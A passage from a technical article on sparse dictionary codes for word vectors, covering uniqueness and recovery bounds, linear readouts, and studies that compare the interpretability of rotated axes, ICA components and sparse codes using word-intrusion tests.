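Dictionaries with random Gaussian entries reach the ceiling with probability 1, but highly structured ones can fall far short of it. For example, combining the raw axes in 256 dimensions with a Hadamard basis, whose axes have entries of +1/16 and −1/16, gives a dictionary of 512 atoms. Every raw axis overlaps every Hadamard axis by only 1/16 in magnitude. Yet for suitable choices, the sum of 16 raw axes equals the sum of 16 Hadamard axes, so a vector can have two equally sparse codes with 16 atoms each, far below the ceiling of 128 for 256 dimensions.

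Nobody can compute the spark of a large general dictionary in practice, because that means checking an astronomical number of subsets. Coherence is much easier, since it requires only the pairwise dot products, and it gives a lower limit on the spark. Take any p atoms and write down their table of dot products. It has 1 on the diagonal and at most μ elsewhere. If (p − 1)μ is less than 1, the diagonal entry in each row outweighs the rest of the row together, which makes the atoms independent. So the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, and the sparse code is unique if

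s < ½(1 + 1/μ).

With d = 300 and M = 3,000, the lowest coherence the Welch bound permits is 0.055, so this condition covers at most 9 active atoms. For a random dictionary with a coherence of about 0.3, it covers at most 2.

| What is known about the dictionary (d = 300, M = 3,000) | Active atoms with guaranteed uniqueness |
|---|---|
| Its spark is 301, the maximum | 150 |
| Its coherence is at the Welch bound | 9 |
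| Its coherence is 0.3, as for random directions | 2 |

The first and last rows can describe the same dictionary. In a random Gaussian dictionary, codes that use up to 150 atoms are unique, but the dictionary's coherence can guarantee this only for codes that use up to 2. A coherence guarantee that covers only a few atoms is therefore not evidence that recovery fails with more.

The GloVe word vector codes of Faruqui and colleagues had about 270 active atoms in 300 dimensions, nearly twice the ceiling of 150, so no dictionary could make them unique by sparsity. Their smaller set of codes had about 10 of 500 atoms active in 50 dimensions. That is below the ceiling of 25 but above 4, the largest number of active atoms for which coherence could guarantee uniqueness.

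### Finding the code

A unique code may still be hard to find. There are about 5 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 9 atoms from 3,000, so trying them all is impractical. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every dictionary and every vector. Bruckstein and colleagues describe two shortcuts that work if the code is sparse enough.

Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy method. It picks the atom that best matches the vector, refits the weights of all the atoms picked so far, subtracts their weighted sum from the vector, and repeats the search on the remainder. Ten rounds on 3,000 atoms take a small computer very little time. Basis pursuit instead looks for the code that reproduces the vector exactly with the smallest total weight, Σ|aᵢ|. This is a standard linear programming problem, and it uses the same preference for small weights that led to diplomacy in the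 code for "ambassador".

Both shortcuts find the right code whenever s < ½(1 + 1/μ), the same condition as for uniqueness. The first greedy step illustrates why. Suppose that s atoms are active and the largest weight is 1. The dot product of the atom with that weight and the vector is at least 1 − (s − 1)μ, because each other active atom can reduce it by at most μ. An inactive atom's dot product with the vector is at most sμ. The greedy method therefore picks an active atom if 1 − (s − 1)μ > sμ, which rearranges to the condition above.

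Outside the guarantee, both the greedy method and basis pursuit can return the wrong code. In the toy plane without sport, a word with one part country and one part office lies at (1, 1). Its dot product is 1 with each of these atoms and 1.34 with diplomacy, so the greedy method picks diplomacy first and ends with 1.12 × diplomacy + 0.5 × country. Basis pursuit gives the same answer because it minimizes the total weight, which is 1.62 for this code and 2 for the true one. In some known examples, a vector has a code with a handful of atoms, but the greedy method returns one with as many atoms as dimensions.

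For good dictionaries, however, basis pursuit succeeds far beyond the coherence condition. This is the main result of compressed sensing, a field that grew up around 2006 to reconstruct signals from few measurements. There are dictionaries for which basis pursuit recovers every s-sparse code exactly, provided that d is at least a constant times

s log(M/s).

The required dimension grows in proportion to s and only logarithmically with M. Random dictionaries have the necessary property, called restricted isometry, with high probability. It requires every weighted sum of a few atoms to have nearly the length it would have if those atoms were perpendicular. Unlike coherence, which covers only pairs of atoms, it covers larger groups. The three vectors at 120 degrees fail it when the groups include all three.

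All of this assumes that x equals Da exactly, which is never true of real word vectors. In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) warn that the search for a sparse code is in general unstable, meaning that a slight change to the vector can change the answer completely. They prove that recovery is stable if the dictionary has favourable structure and the code is sparse enough.

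Noise is also why the number of dimensions matters. With unlimited precision, one dimension would be enough for any number of yes-or-no features. Feature 1 could have the weight ½, feature 2 the weight ¼, feature 3 the weight ⅛ and so on, and the binary digits of the sum would show which features are active. This doesn't require sparsity, but a disturbance in the tenth digit ruins the tenth feature. Shi and colleagues count what is possible at limited precision. If each coordinate lies between −1 and 1 and only differences of 0.01 are detectable, one coordinate has about 201 distinguishable values, or 7.6 bits. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 10 active features out of 3,000, or 94 bits. So at this precision, any decoder needs at least 13 dimensions even to identify which 10 features are active.

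### One dot product for each concept

Basis pursuit uses the whole vector to choose the coefficients of all the atoms jointly. A layer of a neural network cannot do that in one step, and neither can a researcher who wants a fixed direction for "is about dogs". Both rely on linear readouts bᵢ · x. Garg and colleagues study how many dimensions these readouts require.

They keep the setup of the rank proof, x = Az, but let at most s of the M features be active, each with a value between −1 and 1. They require that every readout is within ε of the true value for every such input, without exception. They prove that a dimension proportional to

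s² log M / ε²

is enough, and that, for a fixed ε below ½, a dimension proportional to at least

(s² / log s) · log(M/s)

is necessary. The two differ only by logarithmic factors. At fixed s and ε, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the dimension, as in compressed sensing. The dependence on s has changed from linear to nearly quadratic.

The table compares the formulas for a million features, with every constant set to 1. The true constants are different, so the numbers show only how the formulas grow and can't be used as sizes for an actual network.

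| Active features, s | Sparse optimisation: s ln(M/s) | One linear readout, necessary: (s²/ln s) ln(M/s) | One linear readout, sufficient: s² ln M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 | 104 | 124 |
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 30 | 312 | 2,756 | 12,434 |

The proof that s² log M suffices uses the coin-toss directions. Each feature is stored and read along the same direction, so bᵢ = aᵢ. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/s, then s active features can disturb any readout by at most s × ε/s = ε. Coin tosses produce such directions once d is about 4 log M / μ², and because μ = ε/s, this d grows as s². With natural logarithms, M = 3,000 and ε = ½, the construction needs 128 dimensions for s = 1 and about 12,800 for s = 10. For 300-dimensional word vectors, it therefore guarantees this error bound for only one active concept at a time.

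The converse is harder to prove, because a feature's readout direction need not be its storage direction. An obvious approach would be to show that many directions in a small space must overlap. This fails, because overlapping storage directions do no harm by themselves. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular directions cᵢ and add a multiple of one fixed vector to all of them for storage, and a multiple of another fixed vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all of them for readout. All the storage directions can then be almost parallel to each other, and so can all the readout directions, yet the readouts still work. Only the products bᵢ · aⱼ count. (The trick needs long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and ε is small, each feature's two directions must nearly coincide and different features must be nearly perpendicular.)

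Their argument therefore uses the matrix BᵀA, which contains these products and has rank at most d, as in the rank proof for rotations.

1. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon limits how low the rank of a nearly diagonal matrix can be. If an n-by-n matrix has ones on the diagonal and entries smaller than η elsewhere, its rank is at least proportional to log n / (η² log(1/η)). Applied to BᵀA with η of about ε/s, this means that if d is too small, some readout responds to some other feature by more than ε/s.
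2. One such pair is not enough for a contradiction, since a single small disturbance is harmless. But the theorem applies equally to any smaller group of features. If d is below the stated bound, every group of M/(4s + 1) features contains an interfering pair.
3. Draw a dot for each feature and connect the interfering pairs. By Turán's theorem, a classical result on graphs, a drawing in which every group of this size contains a connected pair has at least 2sM connections. So at least one readout is disturbed by 2s other features.
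4. At least s of these disturb it in the same direction. Activate those s together, and the readout is off by more than ε, which contradicts the requirement.

The theorem also requires ε to be larger than √5 · s^1.5/√M. With ε just below ½, s can be at most 5 for 3,000 atoms and about 36 for a million. The lower bound is therefore useful for large dictionaries with few active atoms, but it does not apply to the GloVe codes with 270 active atoms.

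Garg and colleagues show that using a ReLU, which did well in the small examples, does not change how the necessary dimension grows with s. They consider features that are only 0 or 1 and require only a threshold tᵢ that bᵢ · x exceeds exactly when feature i is active. For s below √M, the necessary dimension is again proportional to (s²/log s) log(M/s). Adding a constant and applying an increasing function such as the ReLU cannot separate cases whose dot products are in the wrong order. The one-dimensional example is consistent with this result because it is exact only for s = 1, where s² equals s.

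The encoder of a sparse autoencoder has this form, with one dot product, one constant and one ReLU for each atom. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) relate this to a proof that such autoencoders recover codes less well than compressed sensing allows, and report that encoders with an extra layer recover them better. The atoms could be right even where the encoder computes their weights incorrectly.

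Accuracy on every input is a strict requirement, because the worst case in step 4 needs s features that all push one readout the same way, and real words may rarely combine such features. If interference has random signs, it grows roughly like √s instead of s, and a dimension proportional to s would often be enough. Guaranteeing accuracy on every input takes a dimension that grows like s², but a particular set of word vectors may need fewer dimensions.

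### Why this does not break the rank limit

The rank proof ruled out more than d exact linear readouts, even if only one feature is ever active. Garg and colleagues use linear readouts for exponentially many features by allowing an error of ε and limiting the number of active features. They need both. Allowing error lets BᵀA have small off-diagonal entries, which lowers the rank it needs. These entries add up across the active features, so the number of active features must be limited. If all M could be active together, the sum over thousands of features would overwhelm the signal.

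The rank limit still applies to average error. Shi and colleagues show that if M features in d dimensions are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², the squared errors of any linear readout, summed over all features, total at least (M − d)σ². For 3,000 features in 300 dimensions, a linear readout therefore explains at most 10 per cent of the variance on average, no matter how rare the features are. This seems to conflict with reading every feature to within a small ε.

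The same dot products can classify every feature correctly and still have a large squared error, which resolves the conflict. In a dictionary at the Welch bound with 3,000 yes-or-no features, where any two atoms overlap by 0.055 in absolute value and each feature is active in one word out of a thousand, a word has about three active features. For a word with exactly three, the dot product is at least 1 − 2 × 0.055 = 0.89 for an active feature and at most 3 × 0.055 = 0.16 for an inactive one, so a threshold at ½ sorts all 3,000 correctly. But the squared overlaps of one atom with the others add up to 9, and the variance of each feature is about 0.001, so the mean squared error is about 0.009 for each feature. That is nine times the error of a decoder that ignores the vector and always guesses zero.

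A linear readout of a rare feature can have a low R² even when the vector contains the feature, because the feature is nearly always zero and small disturbances on 999 words outweigh the one word where it is present. So a low R² is weak evidence that a concept is missing from a vector. It needs to be reported along with whether the task was to estimate the feature's value or to detect whether the feature was present.

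### When nobody knows the dictionary

So far we have assumed that the atoms are known and only the weights must be found. Real word vectors don't come with a list of atoms. Klindt and colleagues call the assumption of known directions unrealistic for neural networks and turn to sparse coding, which has to estimate the atoms as well. The usual procedure alternates between finding sparse weights with the atoms fixed and adjusting the atoms with the weights fixed, keeping each atom's length at 1. Each step is manageable on its own, but the full procedure can reach different solutions from different starting points. Even a perfect search couldn't determine which dictionary was correct if several explained the data equally well.

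Listing the atoms in another order, or doubling an atom and halving its weights, gives a different dictionary that fits the data equally well. At best, then, one can recover the dictionary up to order and scale, which is enough for naming atoms.

Sparse data can determine the atoms. When s = 1, every word lies on one of M lines through the origin, and each line gives the direction of one atom. When s = 2, every word lies in a plane spanned by two atoms. Any two vectors share a plane through the origin, but in a high-dimensional space a third lies in that plane only by coincidence or because all three words use the same two atoms. Three words are therefore enough to identify a plane. Two planes that share one atom meet along that atom's line. For example, the plane of fish and sea and the plane of fish and food meet along the direction for fish. The same method works for larger s, with s-dimensional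 subspaces instead of planes.

The classical uniqueness conditions can be read from this picture:

- Any 2s atoms must be independent, so the spark must exceed 2s. Otherwise two subspaces could meet where they have no atom in common.
- The data must contain more than s words for every possible group of s atoms.
- The weights must vary enough that no subspace appears by accident.

The amount of data needed grows quickly with s. With 3,000 atoms and s = 2, there are about 4.5 million pairs. Three words for each pair makes about 13.5 million words, several times the vocabulary of any usual set of word vectors. With s = 10, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ groups of ten atoms.

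The data need not include every group. To isolate "fish", one needs a few groups that share only "fish". If 3,000 atoms are arranged in a circle, the 3,000 groups of ten neighbours are enough to isolate every atom, because the group that ends with an atom and the group that begins with it share only that atom. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) proves that a polynomial number of distinct groups can be enough even when the data are noisy. It also shows that some or all of the atoms remain recoverable if the spark condition fails or if the assumed number of atoms is too high. The second case matters in practice because whoever fits a dictionary has to choose M without knowing how many concepts there are.

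The remaining requirement is that concepts occur in varied combinations. If every word that involved fish also involved the sea, every subspace containing the fish atom would also contain the sea atom. These subspaces would intersect in the plane spanned by both atoms, never in a single line, and any two directions in that plane would explain the words equally well. A larger vocabulary would help only if it included words that separate the two concepts.

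The GloVe codes with 270 active atoms cannot meet the first condition, because 540 atoms cannot be independent in 300 dimensions. For the set with 10 active atoms in 50 dimensions, the condition requires every group of 20 of the 500 atoms to be independent. This is possible, but Faruqui and colleagues had no practical way to check every group.

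## Coherence tests on word vectors: rotation against sparse expansion

The uniqueness conditions concern whether anyone can recover a code from the vectors, but only tests on real vectors can show whether a reader will find a concept in an atom's top words. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues found that sparse overcomplete codes were easier to interpret than the original word vectors. In 2017, Park and colleagues found the opposite, and found that rotated axes were easier to interpret than either.

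### Spotting the intruder

Both studies use a form of the word intrusion test, which *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes as the de facto standard for measuring interpretability. The experimenter sorts the vocabulary by its coordinates on one axis, takes the top few words and adds an intruder. Faruqui and colleagues give the example "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", with "identity" as the intruder. If judges can pick out the intruder, the other words presumably have something in common.

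The intruder must rank in the bottom half of the list for the tested axis and in the top 10 per cent on some other axis. The second condition keeps out words that would stand out merely because they are rare or specialised. With five words on the card, a judge who guesses is right 20 per cent of the time.

The test covers only the few top-ranked words on an axis. It does not check whether the coordinate still tracks the concept for lower-ranked words, or whether another axis has the same concept at its top.

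### Sparse codes and human judges

Faruqui and colleagues fitted a sparse code to each of four sets of word vectors, using the penalised reconstruction described earlier. The sets were the GloVe, skip-gram and 50-dimensional vectors already mentioned, and a 48-dimensional multilingual set, which they expanded to 960 atoms. They considered only settings that left at least 90 per cent of the weights at zero, and chose those that gave the best agreement with human ratings of 353 word pairs.

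On seven other tasks, such as classifying movie reviews and news posts, the sparse codes averaged 75.2 points and the original vectors 71.0. The gain was 3.2 points for GloVe but only 1.4 for skip-gram, whose agreement with human similarity ratings fell from 43.6 to 41.7. Replacing every non-zero weight of a non-negative code with 1 worked slightly better, at 4.8 points above the original vectors, so for these tasks which atoms are active matters much more than how strongly they are active.

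Faruqui and colleagues also varied the size of the GloVe dictionary from 300 atoms to 6,000. The average task score rose with every step up to 3,000 atoms, a tenfold expansion, and then declined. These scores measure usefulness to a classifier, and the researchers did not repeat the intrusion test at each size, so the results don't show how many interpretable atoms a 300-dimensional space can provide.

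The intrusion test used the 25 axes with the highest variance from each of the four sets, giving 100 questions for the original vectors and 100 for the sparse codes. Three judges answered all the questions and found the intruder in 57 per cent of those on the original vectors and 71 per cent of those on the sparse codes. The paper's text describes this as a rise in agreement between the judges, but its table lists these figures as accuracies and shows agreement rising from 70 to 77 per cent. If each question counts once, the gap of 14 points is about two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

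### Rotated axes and the distance ratio

Park and colleagues trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors on the English Wikipedia, with 300 dimensions and a vocabulary of 306,491 words, and rotated them by a family of criteria that Crawford and Ferguson published in 1970. Writing wᵢⱼ for the coordinate of word i on axis j, the rotation minimises

(1 − κ) Σ wᵢⱼ² wᵢₗ² + κ Σ wᵢⱼ² wₕⱼ².

The first sum runs over all words i and all pairs of different axes j and l. It is small if each word has large coordinates on only a few axes, and it is the simple criterion that nearly recovered the country and office axes in the toy plane. The second sum runs over all axes j and all pairs of different words i and h. It is small if only a few words have large coordinates on each axis. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two sums.

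Park and colleagues tried four values of κ that have names in psychology. Quartimax sets κ to 0, factor parsimony to 1, varimax to 1/p, and parsimax to (m − 1)/(p + m − 2), where p is the number of words and m is the number of axes. For this vocabulary the parsimax value is only about 0.001, but the second sum, over pairs of words on one axis, has about 1,000 times as many terms as the first, over pairs of axes for one word. Parsimax therefore gives the two sums equal total weight.

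With 300 axes in each rotated set and 3,000 atoms in each sparse code, human judging would have taken too long. Park and colleagues instead computed a distance ratio, which they adapted from earlier work. For one axis, let w₁ to w₅ be the top five words and v the intruder. The cosine distance between two words is 1 minus their cosine. Then

- intra = the average distance between two of the top words,
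- inter = the average distance between v and a top word,
- distance ratio = inter / intra.

A ratio near 1 means the intruder is about as far from the top words as they are from each other. A higher ratio should mean the intruder is easier to spot. Three intruders were drawn for each axis, and the results were combined over all axes.

| Vectors | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.258 | 1.095 |
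| Sparse code, 3,000 atoms | 1.089 | 1.050 |
| Sparse code, non-negative weights | 1.081 | 1.074 |
| Parsimax, orthogonal | 1.596 | 1.261 |
| Varimax, orthogonal | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Varimax, oblique | 1.398 | 1.222 |
| Factor parsimony, oblique | 1.145 | 1.081 |

Parsimax was best for skip-gram and varimax for GloVe. The orthogonal rotation scored higher than the oblique one at every value of κ, although the oblique rotations agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. With factor parsimony, the orthogonal rotation scored little better than the original vectors and the oblique one scored worse, so having few large coordinates per word matters more than having few per axis. The sparse codes came last or nearly last in both columns.

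### One good end for each axis

The doubled limit of 2d names for a rotation is useful only if the words at both ends of each axis are coherent. Park and colleagues tested this by computing the ratio for the words with the lowest values on each axis as well as those with the highest. For the best skip-gram rotation, the high ends scored 1.596 and the low ends 1.499, both better on average than the raw axes.

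However, an axis rarely has two coherent ends. Across the 300 axes, the scores of the two ends had a rank correlation of −0.73. On one axis, for example, the low end lists months ("october, july, april"), while the high end begins "criticizes, excelled, tended" and has no obvious theme. Where both ends were readable, words from one end often follow words from the other in a sentence. One such axis has "depends, depend, rely" at the top and "on, upon, onto" at the bottom.

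The readable end of an axis is also easy to find without any judging, since it is usually the one whose top words have larger coordinates. When Park and colleagues chose that end for each axis, the score rose to 2.442. They describe the overall score as an average of ratios, but the formula they print contains a quotient of two sums. The 2.442 figure suggests that they used the quotient. If the scores were plain averages, the rejected ends would average 1.596 + 1.499 − 2.442 = 0.653, which would mean that intruders lie much closer to the listed words than those words lie to each other. A quotient of sums avoids this odd result. It also gives incoherent axes more weight than coherent ones, because their top words are further apart and add more to the denominator.

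Tests with human judges give similar results for independent component analysis (ICA), which engineers developed to separate mixed signals, such as several voices in one recording. ICA first rescales the space so that the words spread equally in all directions, then rotates it to the axes on which the words' coordinates are distributed least like a bell curve. Mixtures of independent signals tend towards a bell curve, so these axes are good candidates for the unmixed signals. Like any change of basis, ICA gives at most d axes.

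Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, applied ICA to 512-dimensional skip-gram vectors. They tested both ends of all 512 components with 1,024 questions, each containing four top words and one intruder. Three annotators found the intruder for 42 per cent of the ICA ends, compared with 31 per cent for the raw axes. All three agreed on the right word in 190 cases for ICA and 90 for the raw axes.

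For each ICA component, Musil and Mareček looked at the words whose largest coordinate, ignoring signs, is on that component. In about seven in ten components, more than 70 per cent of these words were at one end, and the annotators usually found only one end readable. Musil and Mareček therefore treat about 50 per cent as the highest score to expect. Allowing for lucky guesses on the unreadable ends raises that maximum to 60 per cent, but 42 per cent is still much closer to it than a comparison with 100 per cent would suggest. Both studies suggest that d is a more realistic limit on the number of names than 2d.

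### Where the conflict comes from

The studies of Faruqui and Park conflict only on coherence. On the five tasks they share, the sparse skip-gram codes beat the original vectors by an average of 1.1 points in one study and 0.7 in the other. The disagreement must come from how Faruqui and Park measured coherence, or from differences in the codes that don't show up in the task scores.

One difference is that Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 axes with the highest variance, while Park and colleagues tested all of them. High-variance axes tend to have large coordinates, and in the rotated vectors the size of the top coordinates had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the distance ratio, so the 25 axes were probably much more coherent than the rest. They made up half of the axes of the 50-dimensional vectors, a twelfth of those of the original GloVe vectors, and less than 1% of the 3,000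 atoms. The pooled score for the original vectors also includes the multilingual set, which came from methods that single out particular directions, so its axes were less arbitrary than those of GloVe or skip-gram.

Tests on unselected axes confirm that selecting axes raised the scores. Şenel and colleagues gave five people questions on all 300 axes of ordinary GloVe vectors. The participants found 28 per cent of the intruders, half the rate of Faruqui's judges on the original vectors.

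Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, also ran the human test on unselected sparse codes. They fitted Faruqui's codes to GloVe and skip-gram vectors, this time with 1,000 atoms, and drew 300 atoms at random. Three crowd workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The sparse codes again scored higher than the original vectors.

| Study and vectors | Judge | Axes tested | Original | Sparse code |
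|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, four sets pooled | People | 25 per set, highest variance | 57% | 71% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | People | 300, all or random | 23% | 28% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, skip-gram | People | 300, all or random | 26% | 42% |
| Park and colleagues, GloVe | Cosine distances | All | 1.095 | 1.050 |
| Park and colleagues, skip-gram | Cosine distances | All | 1.258 | 1.089 |

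With 300 questions for each figure, the skip-gram gap is about four standard errors and the GloVe gap only one and a half. So choosing the best axes made both kinds of vector look far more readable than they are, but it doesn't explain why the sparse codes do better than the originals with human judges, even on random atoms, and worse with cosine distances.

The distances themselves are a likely cause. Park and colleagues do not specify whether they took the cosines from the original word vectors or from the vectors under test. The choice can make a large difference for an oblique rotation or a sparse code, but it makes none for an orthogonal rotation, which preserves every cosine. Suppose that five related words have cosines of 0.6 with each other in the original space and 0.1 with the intruder. The distances are 0.4 and 0.9, and the ratio is 2.25. If the sparse code halves every cosine,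 the distances become 0.7 and 0.95, and the ratio drops to 1.36, although a human judge would still see the same six words.

Halving every cosine would also leave the order of word pairs by similarity unchanged, so it would not affect scores on a benchmark that compares rankings. In Park's tests, the sparse code agreed with human similarity rankings slightly better than the original skip-gram vectors (0.390 against 0.374), and it still had the lower distance ratio. Later work has not settled on a convention that would avoid the problem. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) computes the same kind of ratio for ICA axes from straight-line distances between the transformed vectors. The rescaling step of ICA changes those distances too.

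The sparse codes may also have differed between studies. Park and colleagues used the penalty λ that Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for other vectors. The same λ can give a much denser code on longer vectors. Doubling the length of every vector quadruples the squared error but only doubles the total weight, which has the same effect on the code as halving λ. Park and colleagues do not report what share of their weights was zero.

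The human results deserve more weight in judging whether sparse codes are more readable than raw axes, because the distance ratio is only meant to approximate readability to people, and Park and colleagues did not check their ratio against human answers. The improvement from raw axes to sparse codes looks real for skip-gram and small for GloVe. No human test in these studies compares the readability of rotated axes and sparse codes on the same vectors.

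A language model could make such a test affordable. Musil and Mareček also gave their questions to GPT-3.5, which found 467 intruders at the ends of the ICA axes and 292 at the ends of the raw axes. Human judges also found more on the ICA axes (426, against 317 on the raw axes). Because GPT-3.5 tended to choose words at certain positions in the list, Musil and Mareček asked it each question five times, rotating the word order, and counted the question as solved if at least three answers were right. Principal axes scored 274, lower than the raw axes, probably because principal component analysis puts as much information as it can into its first few axes and leaves little for the rest.

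### Up to 270 atoms for one word

Faruqui's codes for GloVe and skip-gram are 91 to 92 per cent zeros, but an average word still uses about 270 atoms for GloVe and 240 for skip-gram, well above the uniqueness ceiling of 150. A word's rank on an atom in the intrusion test may therefore depend on the fitting method. If the same vector has another code with no more active atoms, that code can give the word a different weight, which can change the atom's top five words. Although the penalty on total weight selects a particular code, a coherent list shows only that the method found a readable direction, not that the vectors allow no other weights.

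The level of sparsity was also partly a choice, because the search accepted only settings with at least 90 per cent zeros, and both 300-dimensional sets ended just above that floor. The averages can also understate how many atoms a particular word uses. The 50-dimensional set averages about 10 active atoms per word, below its ceiling of 25. Yet Faruqui and colleagues report that three animal words in this set share 102 active atoms, so each of them must have at least 102, about ten times the average.

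*Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) uses a dictionary for 300-dimensional fastText vectors made up of the vectors of 3,000 common words, plus 11 directions for grammatical properties such as "noun" or "past tense". Every atom therefore has a label. The code for "carbon" begins with 0.79 × nitrogen and includes smaller amounts of fossil, wood and greenhouse. The labels can be misleading, however. The top words for the atom "shall" are "henceforth", "herein" and "hereafter", so this atom represents formal, slightly archaic language.

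How sparse a code can be before it loses too much depends heavily on the task. At Templeton's preferred setting, an average word has 20 non-zero weights. Vectors rebuilt from these codes solved 33 per cent of a set of word analogies, compared with 88 per cent for the original vectors. With about 127 non-zero weights, the rebuilt vectors solved 83 per cent. Sparsity affected the classification of film reviews much less, and the 20-weight codes did slightly better than the original vectors (86.5 against 85.4 per cent).

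### What an average leaves out

An average over axes cannot show how many concepts each method can name, even if it measures coherence perfectly. In an invented example, a rotation gives 300 axes, of which 180 (60 per cent) are coherent, and a sparse code gives 3,000 atoms, of which 600 (20 per cent) are coherent. If each coherent axis or atom has a distance ratio of 2 and every other has a ratio of 1, the average is 1.6 for the rotation and 1.2 for the sparse code. The rotation scores higher, although the sparse code has more than three times as many readable labels.

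These invented averages are not far from Park's scores of 1.596 and 1.089 for skip-gram, so his result is compatible with a sparse code that names more concepts than the rotation does. It doesn't show that the sparse code names more, because the overall ratio alone doesn't determine the number of coherent axes.

The human tests allow a rough count. Suppose that judges always find the intruder on a coherent axis and guess on the others. If a share q of the axes is coherent, the judges will be right on a share q + (1 − q)/5, and so

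q = (accuracy − 0.2) / 0.8.

Real judges sometimes miss an easy intruder or use a partial clue to find one on a weak axis, so the results are only estimates.

Subramanian and colleagues provide the most useful figures here because they sampled atoms at random. Their paper mainly presents their own method, SPINE, a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a hidden layer in which most units stay at zero. Each of SPINE's 1,000 hidden units takes one dot product with the word vector, adds a constant, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The training objective combines the reconstruction error with two other terms. One penalises a unit if its average value over all words exceeds 0.15, and the other pushes every value z towards 0 or 1 by penalising z(1 − z). Without the last term, a unit could avoid the penalty on its average by being slightly active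 for every word.

| Axes, all from 300-dimensional vectors | Number | Intruders found | Estimated coherent axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 300 | 23% | 11 |
| GloVe, Faruqui's sparse code | 1,000 | 28% | 102 |
| GloVe, SPINE | 1,000 | 68% | 604 |
| Skip-gram, original | 300 | 26% | 23 |
| Skip-gram, Faruqui's sparse code | 1,000 | 42% | 272 |
| Skip-gram, SPINE | 1,000 | 75% | 685 |

By this estimate SPINE has two coherent atoms for every dimension, which no rotation could match even if all 300 of its axes were perfect. A comparison with Şenel's thesaurus-trained vectors shows how much the average conceals. Their judges found 71 per cent of the intruders on those vectors, slightly more than the 68 per cent for SPINE on GloVe. But there are only 300 axes, so the estimate is 190 coherent ones against 604. (The two tests used different judges and vocabularies, and Şenel's method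 had the help of a thesaurus.)

The count can overstate the number of distinct concepts, because the top words of several atoms can express the same one. Among the strongest SPINE atoms for "mathematics", one lists "university, professor, graduate, degree, bachelor" and another "sciences, honorary, faculty, chemistry, bachelor", which a reader might well give the same name. Templeton mentions an earlier study in which Zhang and colleagues learned atoms so redundant that they had to merge near-duplicates before naming them. If each concept had two atoms on average, which is quite possible, the count of 604 would fall to about 300. Subramanian and colleagues did not report a count of distinct themes.

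A long enough list will also contain some readable atoms by chance, so a raw count of coherent atoms means little until one subtracts the number expected from as many random directions. Raw axes are close to arbitrary directions, and by the estimate above, about 4 per cent of them are coherent for GloVe and 8 per cent for skip-gram. At those rates, 1,000 random directions would include about 37 coherent ones for GloVe and 76 for skip-gram, and 3,000 would include about 111 and 228. Faruqui's codes and SPINE both exceed the figures for 1,000 directions.

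### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Both methods have to start from the same vectors and vocabulary. Şenel and colleagues did this by building Faruqui's code, SPINE and Park's parsimax rotation from a single set of GloVe vectors. They scored each axis by comparing its top words with 110 human-compiled word categories, then averaged the scores over the axes, so the result again doesn't account for the number of axes.

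The accuracy of the rebuilt vectors also matters, because a sparse code can easily gain coherence by losing information, while a rotation loses none. Subramanian and colleagues report that using 2,000 or more hidden units improved coherence but severely harmed performance on tasks. In the extreme case, each word could have its own atom, and every label would be perfectly clear but almost useless. Subramanian and colleagues trained SPINE on 15,000 words. On Şenel's vocabulary of 287,847 words, its average agreement with human similarity ratings was only 0.207, compared with 0.552 for the original GloVe vectors and 0.538 for Faruqui's codes. SPINE's 604 coherent atoms may therefore depend on a small vocabulary of frequent words, or on a loss of information that a rotation avoids.

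Both methods should also be tuned by the same criterion. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings by an automatic measure of coherence, with a cap on reconstruction error. For Faruqui's codes they kept the recommended settings, which had been chosen for good similarity scores. Some of the gap between 28 and 68 per cent may come from this difference in tuning.

Judges would then assess axes drawn at random from the full set, including both ends wherever weights can be negative. If distances replace human judges, every method should use distances between the original vectors, so that the same five words and intruder always get the same score. The reported result would be the number of distinct coherent themes, after merging duplicates and subtracting the number found in an equal number of random directions, along with the average number of active atoms per word.

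By this count, a large dictionary can match a rotation even with a low average score. A rotation of a 300-dimensional space can have at most 300 coherent axes, if each gets one name. A dictionary of 3,000 atoms has as many when only a tenth of its atoms are coherent, though judges would then find just 28 per cent of the intruders, which looks barely better than guessing. Duplicates and directions that are coherent by chance would still have to be subtracted from the total. With 300 randomly drawn atoms, the standard error on that score is 2.6 points, or about 100 of the 3,000 atoms, so a close result would need more questions.

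All the successful methods here, including the rotations, favour word vectors with few large coordinates, so a sparse code might be readable because it is sparse and not because it has more atoms than dimensions. Testing a sparse code with exactly 300 atoms would separate the two effects. ICA already comes close to this. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, found that a few of 300 ICA axes were enough to describe a word approximately. For example, "ferrari" is high on an axis for cars and another for Italian things. They also applied ICA separately to word vectors in seven languages and found that the axes matched closely, much more so than principal axes did. A sparse basis of d axes can therefore be both readable and reproducible, which makes it a much stronger baseline for judging an overcomplete dictionary than the raw axes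 that Faruqui and colleagues used.

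## Word-sense tests: do dictionary atoms match meanings known in advance?

Coherence tests check whether a reader can find some meaning in an atom. Words with several senses allow a stricter test, because ordinary dictionaries already list the meanings a method should find. "Bank" can mean a financial institution, the side of a river or the tilting of an aircraft, but its single vector has to represent all three senses.

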